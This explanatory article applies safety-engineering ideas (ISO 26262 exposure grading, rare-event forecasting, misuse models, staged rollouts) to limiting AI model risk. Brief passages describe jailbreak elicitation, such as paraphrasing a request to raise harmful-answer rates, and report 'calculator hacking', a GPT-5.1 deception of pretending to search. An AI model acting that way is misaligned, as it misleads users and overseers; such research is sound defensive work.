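# Limiting exposure as an AI safeguard: staged rollout, rate limits and access tiers

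## Exposure, severity and controllability in safety engineering

In safety engineering, exposure is how much opportunity a hazard has to cause harm. A frayed power cable is equally faulty in a school corridor and a locked cupboard, but it has many more chances to hurt someone in the corridor. The developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model can lower risk by changing the model, for instance by training it to refuse dangerous requests. The developer can also limit the model's exposure by releasing it to a few people before many, vetting the people who get its most dangerous abilities, capping how much each of them uses it, or keeping it out of some countries.

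Since 2011, car makers have had a standard, ISO 26262, under which engineers grade a hazard by its severity, the exposure to it, and how far the people involved can still control it.

### How the automotive scheme works

The scheme appears in the third part of the International Organization for Standardization's *Road vehicles* (2018). The standard covers only injuries to people caused by malfunctioning electronics. It excludes property damage, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out, and it also excludes dangers from a car that works exactly as its designers intended.

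Engineers grade hazardous events, each of which combines a malfunction with a driving situation. Brake failure on a motorway and brake failure in a car park are therefore separate events, and engineers grade them separately. They assign each event one class for severity, one for exposure and one for controllability.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible, such as an aeroplane landing on the road | Controllable in general |
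| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | More than 99% of average drivers can avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year for most drivers, or under 1% of operating time | 90% to 99% can avoid it |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | Once a month or more for an average driver, or 1% to 10% of operating time | Fewer than 90% can avoid it |
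| 4 | (no such class) | Almost every drive, or over 10% of operating time | (no such class) |

The controllability scale runs against its name: C3 is the hardest to control.

Together the three classes determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, where D has the strictest requirements for how the manufacturer develops the part. ISO provides a lookup table, but Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, shows that the level can also be found by adding the class numbers. A sum of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. An event with a sum of 6 or less, or a zero on any of the scales, gets no ASIL and needs only ordinary quality management. Of the 36 combinations without a zero, one is ASIL D and half get no ASIL. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists an airbag that goes off for no reason under D, failed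 brake lights under B, and the failure of the rear lights on both sides under A.

Why should adding class numbers make any sense? Neighbouring exposure classes from E1 to E4 differ by about a factor of ten, and so do the controllability classes from C1 to C3. Adding the numbers is therefore roughly the same as multiplying probabilities, in the way that adding logarithms is. Suppose a part fails λ times per hour, the car spends a share *e* of its time in the dangerous situation, and a share *u* of drivers cannot avoid the harm. If the failure takes effect at once, then

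harmful events per hour = λ × *e* × *u*

If *e* falls tenfold, λ can rise tenfold and the result stays the same. Schildbach's reported limits for parts with a track record on the road follow this tenfold pattern exactly, with 1 incident per billion hours for ASIL D, 10 for C, 100 for B and 1,000 for A. The targets for random hardware failures follow it less closely, with 10 per billion hours for D and 100 for both C and B.

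Severity fits the arithmetic worst. ISO gives no tenfold ratio between one class of injury and the next, so treating one step of injury as equal to a tenfold change in exposure is a convention. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects to calculating with ranked classes at all, because it can put risks in the wrong order. He gives the example of an American military standard that grades hazards by frequency and severity. Under this standard, a one-ounce fuel leak five times an hour gets a lower grade than a ten-pound leak once a week, even though the small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week. Anyone grading a product with very many small uses can make the same mistake.

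### Headlights that fail at night

AUTOSAR, a partnership of companies that standardises car software, analyses a headlight system in its *Safety Use Case Example* (2025). It rates the total loss of the low beam as ASIL B and treats a curvy, unlit rural road as one of the most critical situations, because the driver may lose control and leave the road. AUTOSAR publishes only the grade, so the severity, exposure and controllability classes that follow are one plausible way to reach it.

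A car that leaves the road and hits a tree can kill its driver, so the severity is S3. When a fault has an immediate effect, as this one does, the consultancy Kugler Maag recommends measuring exposure as a share of operating time. It mentions 400 hours a year as a common assumption for a passenger car. If 20 of those hours are on dark, winding roads, the share is 5%, or E3. If 95% of average drivers would manage to brake and stay in their lane, controllability is C2. The sum is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, which corresponds to ASIL B.

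Suppose the manufacturer sells the same car only in a city-state where almost every road has street lamps, and the average driver spends two hours a year on dark, winding roads. That is 0.5% of operating time, or E2, so the sum drops to 7 and the grade to ASIL A, even though the lamp, the wiring and the severity of a crash are unchanged. On the scale for parts with a track record, the tolerable rate rises from 100 incidents per billion hours to 1,000. One more step down in exposure would bring the sum to 6, and the hazard would have no ASIL. In a market where dark rural roads make up 15% of driving, the grade would be ASIL C.

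### What exposure leaves out

That calculation doesn't use the headlights' failure rate. Under ISO 26262, exposure is how often, or for how long, a vehicle is in the dangerous situation. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) reprints the standard's definition, the "state of being in an operational situation that can be hazardous" if the failure happens at the same time. ISO leaves the failure rate out on purpose, because the grade determines how rare the failure has to be and how well it has to be guarded against. An engineer who started by assuming a low failure rate would be assuming the result.

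Some faults can stay hidden because they have no effect until the part is needed, as with a dead airbag before a crash. For such faults, ISO estimates exposure as σ × T, where σ is how often the part is needed and T is how long the fault goes unnoticed. This approximation holds only when the product is small. If a driver has a serious crash once in 100 years and the fault goes unnoticed for two years, exposure is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. Finding the fault in one year would halve the exposure without any change in driving.

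Clause 6.4.3.6 also excludes fleet size from the exposure estimate. A manufacturer may not argue that exposure is low because only some cars have the part; engineers have to assume that every car has it. A fleet of a thousand cars therefore gets the same grade as a fleet of ten million. This is reasonable if the aim is to protect each person on the road to the same standard. It also means that an ASIL does not indicate how many injuries to expect in total, and Koopman and Widen find no explicit requirement in ISO 26262 to quantify the net risk of the whole system.

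The rating depends a good deal on judgement. An engineer who splits the dark rural road into dark rural roads in fog, in rain and in snow gets a lower exposure for each, and could use this to justify a lower grade. ISO warns against this in clause 6.4.2.7, and tells engineers to choose the higher class wherever there is reasonable doubt. Lower grades are tempting because strict ones are expensive. Krisper estimates that turning a borderline D into a C saves half the development effort. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (Schranner, Abassi Misheni and Warnecke, 2020) relays a warning that cost pressure lowers ratings across the industry.

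Even without that pressure, the classes are not obvious. For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 industrial cases of unintended drive force and had two safety engineers review each one. The engineers agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior colleague settled the rest. Nine language models, including GPT-5.5, did much worse at the same task. The best scored 0.261 out of 1 on a metric that weights every ASIL class equally, and misjudged controllability was a major source of the errors.

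### Exposure in disaster research

People who study floods and earthquakes use the word differently. Their usual formula is

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Hazard here is the chance and strength of the event. Exposure is the people and property within its reach, and vulnerability is how badly they suffer if it reaches them. Suppose a river has a 1% chance of a serious flood each year, with 10,000 houses on the flood plain and average damage of $40,000 per flooded house. The expected loss is 0.01 × 10,000 × $40,000, or $4 million a year. Moving half the houses uphill would halve the loss by reducing exposure, although the river would flood as often as before. Putting the houses on stilts would lower vulnerability instead. Many researchers read the formula as a list of what risk depends on rather than as a literal product, since the three terms can influence one another.

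In flood risk, exposure is mostly a count, so twice as many houses means twice the risk, whereas ISO 26262 treats exposure as a probability and requires engineers to leave the number of vehicles out of it. Vulnerability has no exact counterpart in ISO 26262. It covers some of what the standard calls severity and some of what it calls controllability, since a village with a good warning system loses fewer lives in the same flood.

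### What the words mean for an AI model

An AI model's exposure is how many times it is used, by whom, where and with what permissions. This definition draws on car engineering, where exposure refers to dangerous situations, and on disaster research, where it refers to the number of people at risk. Deployment scale is the part of exposure that a developer can easily measure, by counting users, requests, running agents and places.

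The number of users is often a poor measure of exposure, though it is the most familiar one. Ten programmers who each run a thousand copies of a model overnight may send more requests than a whole town asking it for recipes. Exposure also depends on who the users are. If a model can help design a virus, the dangerous situation is a request from someone who wants to release one, and such requests are presumably rarer from vetted vaccine laboratories than from anonymous accounts.

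Permissions matter most for agents, which are models that use tools to run commands, send messages or make payments. An agent that misunderstands an instruction may do no damage if it can only read files, but could destroy a month's work if it has permission to delete them. So a permission changes severity as well as exposure, and it is not clear that the two can be separated here. An agent's own choices also make exposure harder to estimate. Johansson and Sanfridson raise this problem for self-driving cars, whose decisions affect which situations they get into, and conclude that the ISO analysis does not directly suit such cars.

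Places include countries and settings such as a hospital or the control room of a power station. Duration is how long a model, or a flaw in it, stays in use, and the airbag formula applies well here. If users make a dangerous request σ times a day, and a flaw that lets the model answer it lasts T days, the expected number of dangerous answers is σ × T. An operator who fixes the flaw after two days instead of sixty reduces that number by a factor of thirty without turning any users away.

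Controllability in a car depends mostly on whether the driver can react within seconds. It largely disappears without a driver, and Schildbach expects automated vehicles to rate C3 in general because the person inside may be unable to take over. With an AI model, the company that operates it is usually the one that can still prevent harm, and it may have anywhere from seconds to weeks to do so. The operator must be able to see how people use the model, stop a use that looks dangerous, patch the flaw behind it, and if necessary withdraw the model and restore an earlier version. Monitoring comes first because the operator cannot stop a use it does not know about. These measures protect only against further harm, since suspending a user's account does not remove a working poison recipe the user has already saved.

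An operator's control over a model depends largely on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on servers belonging to its developer or a partner, and people reach it through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The operator can keep records, close accounts, and replace the model for everyone at once. With open weights, anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behavior, and run or alter a copy on their own machines. The developer cannot see how those copies are used or recall them, and a safer version helps only the people who choose to switch to it.

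AI developers have mostly based their safety levels on something closer to severity. A capability tier groups models by what they can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies in December 2025, nine of which set capability thresholds. In biology and chemistry, for example, OpenAI's High tier begins where a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and its Critical tier includes models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A model that crosses the High line is in that tier regardless of how many people use it.

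## How risk grows with the number of uses and users

The harm a model does in a year, unlike its capability tier, depends on how much people use it. The arithmetic is simple, and the main difficulty is estimating the chance that a single use ends badly.

### Expected events and the chance of at least one

Suppose people use a model N times, and each use has a chance p of causing harm. Then

expected harmful events = N × p

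chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

If each use has probability p of causing a failure, N independent uses all pass safely with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is small, this is almost equal to 1 − e^(−Np), where e is about 2.718, so the chance depends almost entirely on the product Np.

A failure that happens once in a million uses has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, but at a billion uses a day it happens about 1,000 times a day. Traffic of that size is now normal. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) refers to billions of queries a day. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the American aviation regulator's limit on failures that would prevent a safe landing, which is one per billion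 flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying for a single aircraft. Flight hours and chat requests are different units, but a model that met the same limit per request would still fail about once a day at a billion requests a day.

The two formulas are easy to confuse, but they give nearly the same value only when Np is well below 1. Angell and colleagues give 1 as the value of both in a footnote about a model that gets a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The expected number is 1, but the chance of at least one harmful answer on a given day is 63%, because some days have more than one and others have none.

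### When a tenfold cut in use helps

| Expected events | Chance of at least one | Expected events after a tenfold cut | Chance of at least one after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | almost 100% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 0.005 | 0.5% |

Cutting use tenfold always removes nine-tenths of the expected harmful events. For ordinary harms that add up, such as bad tax advice, the expected number is what matters, so the cut helps in proportion. For a catastrophe so bad that one is too many, the chance of at least one matters more. Going from 50 expected events to 5 barely changes that chance, because at least one is still nearly certain. The cut starts to help when it brings the expected number below about one, and it reduces the chance by a full factor of ten only if the chance was already small.

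Even then, cutting exposure delays the first event. If 50 events a year are expected, the first comes after about a week on average, and if 5 are expected, it comes after about ten weeks. An operator who finds the flaw from near misses in those ten weeks may prevent the catastrophe, but one who learns of the flaw only from the catastrophe itself gains only the delay.

### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

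For the failures that matter most, p is usually too small to measure by counting. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method for replaying past conversations with a new model before release, and reports that it cannot measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

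Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such failures from tests in which none occur. Their method relies on the fact that a query can get a harmless answer and still have some chance of getting a dangerous one, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behavior its elicitation probability. Angell and colleagues later showed how often this chance is small but not zero. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with open weights. When the model always chose the most likely next word, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words partly at random and was given each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

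Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. A deployment of n queries then contains about one query with a probability at least that high. A test of 1,000 queries gives a fair estimate of Q(100) and a rough estimate of Q(1,000), but the developer may need to know Q(1,000,000).

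To get there, Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, and it spreads out the tiny probabilities that would otherwise bunch up near zero. They then turn to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. For many distributions, the largest values approximately follow a curve called the Gumbel distribution. In its upper tail, the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of queries that score above ψ, falls along a straight line:

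log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. A share of 1/n of the queries lies above Q(n), so the score at Q(n) is −(log n + b)/a. Inverting the formula for ψ converts this score back into a probability.

Because the line is straight, each tenfold increase in queries divides −log Q by the same factor. Suppose, as an invented example, that −log Q is 16 for the worst query in 100 and 8 for the worst in 1,000. The probabilities of eliciting the harmful answer are then about 1 in 9 million and 1 in 3,000, so a tester who asked each of 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. If the pattern continues, −log Q falls to 4 for the worst query in 10,000 and 2 for the worst in 100,000, and that last query would produce the harmful answer about one time in seven.

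The argument that the tail should be Gumbel is fairly loose. It rests partly on an analogy with the scaling laws for training language models, and its main support is that the forecasts often work. In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, then put the queries to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. They mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model, instead of sampling thousands of responses to each query. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000.

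When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, the Gumbel method came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across the wider set of tests, it did so 72% of the time, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these errors probably concern minute probabilities, since the average error in plain probability was under 0.02. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method, and low forecasts are the dangerous ones because they make a developer feel safe.

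Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment is harmful, which they call aggregate risk. They found that aggregate risk can be high even when no single query has a high elicitation probability, because many small chances add up. This is the Np formula with a different p for each query. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled real answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. They correctly predicted whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half 75% of the time.

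The deployments studied were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. Going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones requires extrapolating the trend by another three orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked whether it holds at that scale.

### Whether future queries resemble past ones

The forecast also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues say this may not hold, because attackers adapt to a model and users find new uses for it.

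The forecast can also fail when the users stay the same, because a test can miss rare kinds of query, as Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. In one of their experiments, users try to extract a secret password from a model, and specially optimised attacks make up 0.32% of the prompts. At that rate, a random sample of 44 prompts has about a 13% chance of including such an attack, while a sample of 891 has about a 94% chance. A forecast extrapolated from 44 prompts will therefore usually reflect only the milder attacks. Schwarzer and Niekum also used real user prompts marked as toxic to test forecasts of the risk that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated this risk for all eleven models they tested.

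This is stronger evidence against the method than the 34% rate of underestimates in the original experiments, because one model wrote all the queries about a topic in those experiments from the same instructions, and real prompts are more varied. However, an offensive first word is a narrow measure of harm, and the largest of the eleven models had 32 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to frontier systems. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast fits it. This cut the squared error about 60-fold in the password experiment, but they warn that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer.

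For ordinary use the evidence is more encouraging. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They kept the opening of each old conversation, let a newer model write the next reply, and compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior in these replies with the rates after release. OpenAI reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, mostly because the simulation differed from the live product. To measure how much users had changed, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer both old and new conversations in the same simulated setting. The largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had been perfect.

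Past queries predict future ones fairly well over a few months, at least for behaviors common enough to count. The data excluded business customers and developers who use the models through the API. Williams and colleagues also warn against assuming the same stability when a new model can do something its predecessor could not.

Methods that search for rare failures have a related limit. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe a method that starts with random prompts, keeps the fraction with the worst results, generates variations on those, and repeats. If each round keeps a tenth, six rounds reach events with a probability of one in a million. They used it to measure wastefully long answers in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models, with as few as 200 prompts. But the results varied a great deal with the distribution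 of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues say that the probabilities are not estimates of what happens in real use. A model's failure rate, p, depends on who is asking and what they ask, so a developer who changes the mix of users changes p as well as N.

### Accidents and deliberate misuse

An accident is harm that nobody intended, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder. The number of accidents grows with total use, so ten times as many similar users doing similar work will have about ten times as many accidents.

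Deliberate misuse depends much less on total use. A million more people asking for recipes do not add a single cyberattack, whereas one more competent criminal might add several. What matters is how many people with both the intention and the ability to do harm get hold of the model, and what they can do with it:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × damage per success

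In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use these four factors to model nine kinds of cyberattack. They estimated that AI had already raised the risk in seven of them, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. The nine experts who assessed one of the scenarios disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. This makes the effect of limiting exposure harder to estimate, because most limits act on the number of attackers or attempts.

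| Limit | Main factor it lowers | How |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting of users | Attackers | Some people with bad intentions fail the check or do not apply |
| Limits by country | Attackers | People in excluded places need a way round the block |
| Early stages of a rollout | Attackers | Fewer people of every kind have access |
| Rate limits and usage caps | Attempts per attacker | Each account can try less often |
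| Withholding dangerous abilities from unvetted users | Success rate | Attackers have to work with a less useful model |
| Narrow permissions for agents | Damage per success | A hijacked agent can reach less |

Suppose 200 attackers make 50 attempts each, 1% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $100,000 of damage. The total is $10 million. Vetting that keeps out 90% of the attackers reduces this to $1 million only if the people it keeps out have an average success rate. Suppose instead that 180 of the 200 are amateurs with a success rate of 0.1% and the other 20 are professionals with a rate of 9%. The amateurs then account for 9 successes and the professionals for 90. A check that stops every amateur and no professional removes 90% of the attackers but only 9% of the damage, so counting blocked accounts would greatly overstate its benefit.

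The at-least-one formula also applies to a single attacker who needs only one success. If a query draws out a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, someone with 10,000 tries has a 63% chance of getting it, and someone limited to 100 tries has a 1% chance. Rate limits reduce the risk this much only if the attacker keeps asking the same question, and Angell and colleagues found that rewording a question can change the odds enormously. They had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of a request for the best way to spread xenophobia. The small model Phi-4 gave a harmful answer about once in a million tries with the original wording, and 19% of the time with the most effective paraphrase. An attacker who tried all 25 versions five times each, for 125 attempts in total, would have at least a 65% chance of success, compared with about a 1 in 9,000 chance from 125 attempts with the original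 wording.

For the worst kinds of misuse, the number of capable attackers may be small enough for the at-least-one formula to matter again. Suppose ten people in the world would use a model to start an epidemic and could succeed with its help. Releasing it to a random tenth of the public would reach one of them on average, and the chance of reaching at least one would be about two in three. Treating access as random is optimistic, because people with a plan will try harder than most to get in.

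### When every copy fails at once

The formula for the probability of at least one event holds only if the uses are independent, meaning that a failure in one conversation doesn't change the probability of a failure in the next. Human errors in different hospitals are roughly independent. But if a thousand hospitals use the same hosted model, they share the same parameters, standing instructions from the developer and safety filters, and a flaw in any of these affects all of them.

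Suppose each of the thousand hospitals has a one-in-a-thousand chance per day of a serious dosing error. If the errors are independent, there is an average of one a day across all the hospitals. The chance of at least one on any given day is 63%, and there are almost never more than six or seven. Now suppose the errors come from a faulty update that arrives on one day in a thousand and affects every hospital. The average is still one a day, because expected numbers of errors add up whether or not the errors are independent. But now all thousand hospitals make the error on the same day, and there are no errors on the other 999 days out of 1,000.

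Cutting the number of hospitals that use the model from a thousand to a hundred doesn't make a faulty update any less likely, but one would harm a tenth as many hospitals. The benefit can be more than tenfold if hospitals that don't use the model can take in patients from those that do.

Uncertainty about p has a similar effect. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a flaw that causes a failure once in 100,000 uses, and a 90% chance that it has no such flaw. The chance of at least one failure is then 10% at both 100 million and a billion uses, because the flaw, if it exists, will show up either way. Limiting use alone would not lower that chance much unless the developer allowed fewer than about 100,000 uses.

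Real models do change for everyone at once. Williams and colleagues describe "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. This minor deception appeared with the release of GPT-5.1, so it reached all of that model's users together. They also found that rates of misbehavior often changed more during a release's lifetime than between releases, which may be partly due to changes in the model's standing instructions. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual calculations of average time between failures are inadequate for AI, partly because retraining and new releases keep changing the system. They add that harm can spread between connected systems, which would cluster failures even more.

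Misuse can be correlated too. When someone publishes a phrase that gets round a model's refusals, every attacker who reads it becomes more likely to succeed. Safeguards can also share a weakness. Three filters that each miss 1% of attacks will together miss one in a million only if their mistakes are unrelated, and a single trick may well get past all three. Murray, Barrett and colleagues raise the same problem with combining the parts of a safety argument as if they were independent.

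### The benefits lost when use is cut

Most uses of a model benefit someone, so reducing use across the board reduces the benefits along with the harm. Suppose an average use is worth one cent to the user and has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $5,000 of damage, for an expected harm of half a cent. A billion uses a day would then produce $10 million of benefit and $5 million of expected harm. A tenfold cut across the board would prevent $4.5 million of that harm each day but also eliminate $9 million of benefit.

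When benefit and harm both grow in proportion to use, permanently reducing everyone's use is never the best choice. If the average use does more good than harm, the reduction prevents more good than harm, and if the average use does more harm than good, the developer should withdraw the model altogether. A general reduction makes sense when harm grows faster than use, for example when thousands of simultaneous failures would overwhelm the people who have to deal with them. It also makes sense temporarily if the developer doesn't yet know p and can learn it from a smaller number of users.

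Selective cuts can do much better. If 1% of the uses in this example account for 80% of the harm, blocking them saves $4 million a day and costs about $100,000. This makes vetting users and withholding particular abilities attractive, but both depend on telling the dangerous uses apart from the rest. People who attack computer networks and people who defend them use the same skills, so a poorly targeted block may remove some of the most valuable uses along with the most harmful.

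It can therefore be harmful to estimate p too low or too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used very small language models to compare ways of estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. A method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimating was the worse mistake, and a less biased method generally did better when both mistakes were about equally bad. A developer worried about an engineered epidemic has good reason to prefer the high estimate, but the same caution about a model that sometimes gives bad tax advice could keep a useful product from millions of people.

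## How a staged rollout works and what each stage can detect

A developer who doesn't know how often a new model will fail can start with a few users and add more as the evidence comes in. In a staged rollout, the developer releases the model to successively larger groups, and the model must pass a gate (a test or decision) before each expansion. If something goes wrong, the developer can pause the rollout or do a rollback, which withdraws the new version and restores the old one. Software companies and drug regulators used this approach long before chatbots existed.

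### Canary releases and drug trials

Software engineers call a small trial release a canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes sending a small part of the traffic to a new version for a limited time, while the rest stays on the old version, and comparing the two. In its example, a faulty version fails 20% of the requests it receives. If it receives 5% of the traffic, the service as a whole fails 1% of requests. If the canary's error rate is too far from the old version's, the release system should pause and roll back, or call a human. This comparison can't reveal a fault that both versions share.

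*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system at Uber. In its example, a feature goes to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and then 100% of users over five days, while software watches logins, orders and crashes. One version of the system sets the size of the next stage from the loss that the company will tolerate, such as lost trips from no more than 1,000 users. The researchers tested this version on real data with an artificial fault that shifted a common metric by about 5%. It detected the fault after 44 hours on average and needed about 9,400 observations, while the slower of two fixed schedules took 58 hours. Canaries are good at finding common faults like this one. *Canary analysis* (Davidovich and Chamley) reports an estimate by the navigation company Waze that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents.

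Drug trials are much slower, and an outside body, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, can stop them. The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, gives 20 to 100 participants for phase 1, up to several hundred for phase 2 and 300 to 3,000 for phase 3. Phase 1 mostly tests what dose people can tolerate and what the immediate side effects are, while phase 3 tests whether the drug works and is more likely to reveal rare or delayed harm. About 70% of drugs get past phase 1, 33% past phase 2 and 25% to 30% past phase 3. Monitoring continues after approval, in phase 4.

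The European Medicines Agency's *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials* covers criteria for stopping a study and rules for moving to the next dose. It also covers sentinel dosing, in which one person takes the drug before the rest of the first group. AI developers could copy the stopping rules fairly directly. If a developer writes down a rule before the first stage, the rule is harder to dismiss once a launch date is close.

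### From employees to everyone

Companies divide rollouts differently, but for a hosted model the following would be a reasonable design.

| Stage | What the developer measures | Who decides whether to go on | What triggers a pause or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Crashes, bad answers and damaging actions by agents in employees' daily work | Heads of product and safety together | Any serious event |
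| Outside testers | How often, and with how much effort, experts get dangerous help from the model | Head of safety | A trick that works repeatedly |
| Selected customers | Failed tasks, complaints, and agents' actions that customers had to undo | A senior executive, with a veto for the head of safety | A serious incident at any customer |
| Small share of the public | The same, plus signs of abuse, in comparison with people still using the old version | The same executive, using limits set in advance | A metric clearly worse than the old version's, or one confirmed severe event |
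| Everyone | The same, plus slow harms and unexpected uses | No further gate, but staff on duty can roll back without asking | The same |

Outside testers try to make the model fail, so their results don't measure how often it fails in ordinary use. A thousand failed attacks by experts are evidence that the model resists attacks, but they are almost irrelevant to how often it gives bad tax advice.

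In a staged rollout, selected customers get access before the public, partly because the developer knows who they are. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) notes that updating or withdrawing a hosted model causes little disruption while only specific customers have access, though it doesn't recommend a particular schedule.

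In the fourth stage the developer should choose people at random, since volunteers tend to be keener and more skilled than other users. The last expansion moves everyone to the new version, which removes the comparison group. The developer can then only compare the service before and after the change, which Google warns is risky because other things may have changed at the same time. A developer can avoid this by leaving a few users on the old version for a while.

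### The rule of three

Suppose a stage has n uses and no harmful event. If each use has a chance p of causing one, the chance of such a clean run is about e^(−pn). To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with it, set this chance to 5%:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

If a system has been used n times without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule of three to surgeons reporting operations without complications, for any n above 30. A run of 1,000 uses without a failure cannot exclude a failure rate of 0.3%, and excluding a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million such uses.

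The bound means that if the true rate were higher than 3/n, a run this clean would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. This is different from a 95% probability that the true rate is below 3/n.

Drug regulators use the same arithmetic. Under a guideline published by the FDA, treating 100 patients for a year with no serious adverse event gives reasonable assurance that at most 3% of patients a year would have one. Testing self-driving cars this way is impractical. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as the average American driver.

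### Deriving a ramp

The same rule can set the size of the next stage. After n clean uses the rate is at most about 3/n, so a further m uses would cause at most 3m/n expected events. If the developer will tolerate H expected events in a stage, then

m = H × n/3

With H = 10 and n = 1,000, the next stage can have 3,333 uses. If that stage is also clean, the one after can have 11,111. Each clean stage allows the next to be 3.3 times as large, so a stage first passes a billion uses after 12 enlargements.

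On the ramp, a model that fails once in a million uses would cause an average of about two harmful events before failing a gate, or one if the developer stopped at the first event, compared with about 1,000 over a billion uses. The 5% chance of error doesn't add up over the 12 gates, as long as the failure rate is constant. To reach a stage with more than ten expected events, a model must first pass one with more than three, and its chance of doing so without a harmful event is under 5%.

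But the ramp works by letting harmful events happen and counting them. If H is 3, the next stage is the same size as the last one, and if H is lower, the stages shrink. A developer whose model hasn't changed can expand faster by counting the clean uses from all stages so far. Reaching a billion uses then takes 10 enlargements instead of 12 with H = 10. It takes 49 with H = 1, and more than 4,000 with H = 0.01, which is still a lenient limit for an engineered epidemic. Clean uses alone will never justify wide release where a single event is unacceptable. The developer has to use a milder and more frequent event as the signal to stop the rollout, such as an answer that would have helped if the user had been a real attacker, or rely on other evidence.

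Bishop and colleagues treat that other evidence as a prior belief, meaning how sure the developer is before the rollout that the system never fails, or fails too rarely to matter during the test. They calculate how much longer the system can run after a clean record, under the most pessimistic assumptions compatible with that belief. A company that is 80% sure at the start, and wants a 90% chance of no accident, can plan for three times as much driving as it has already done. It could run one test car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third.

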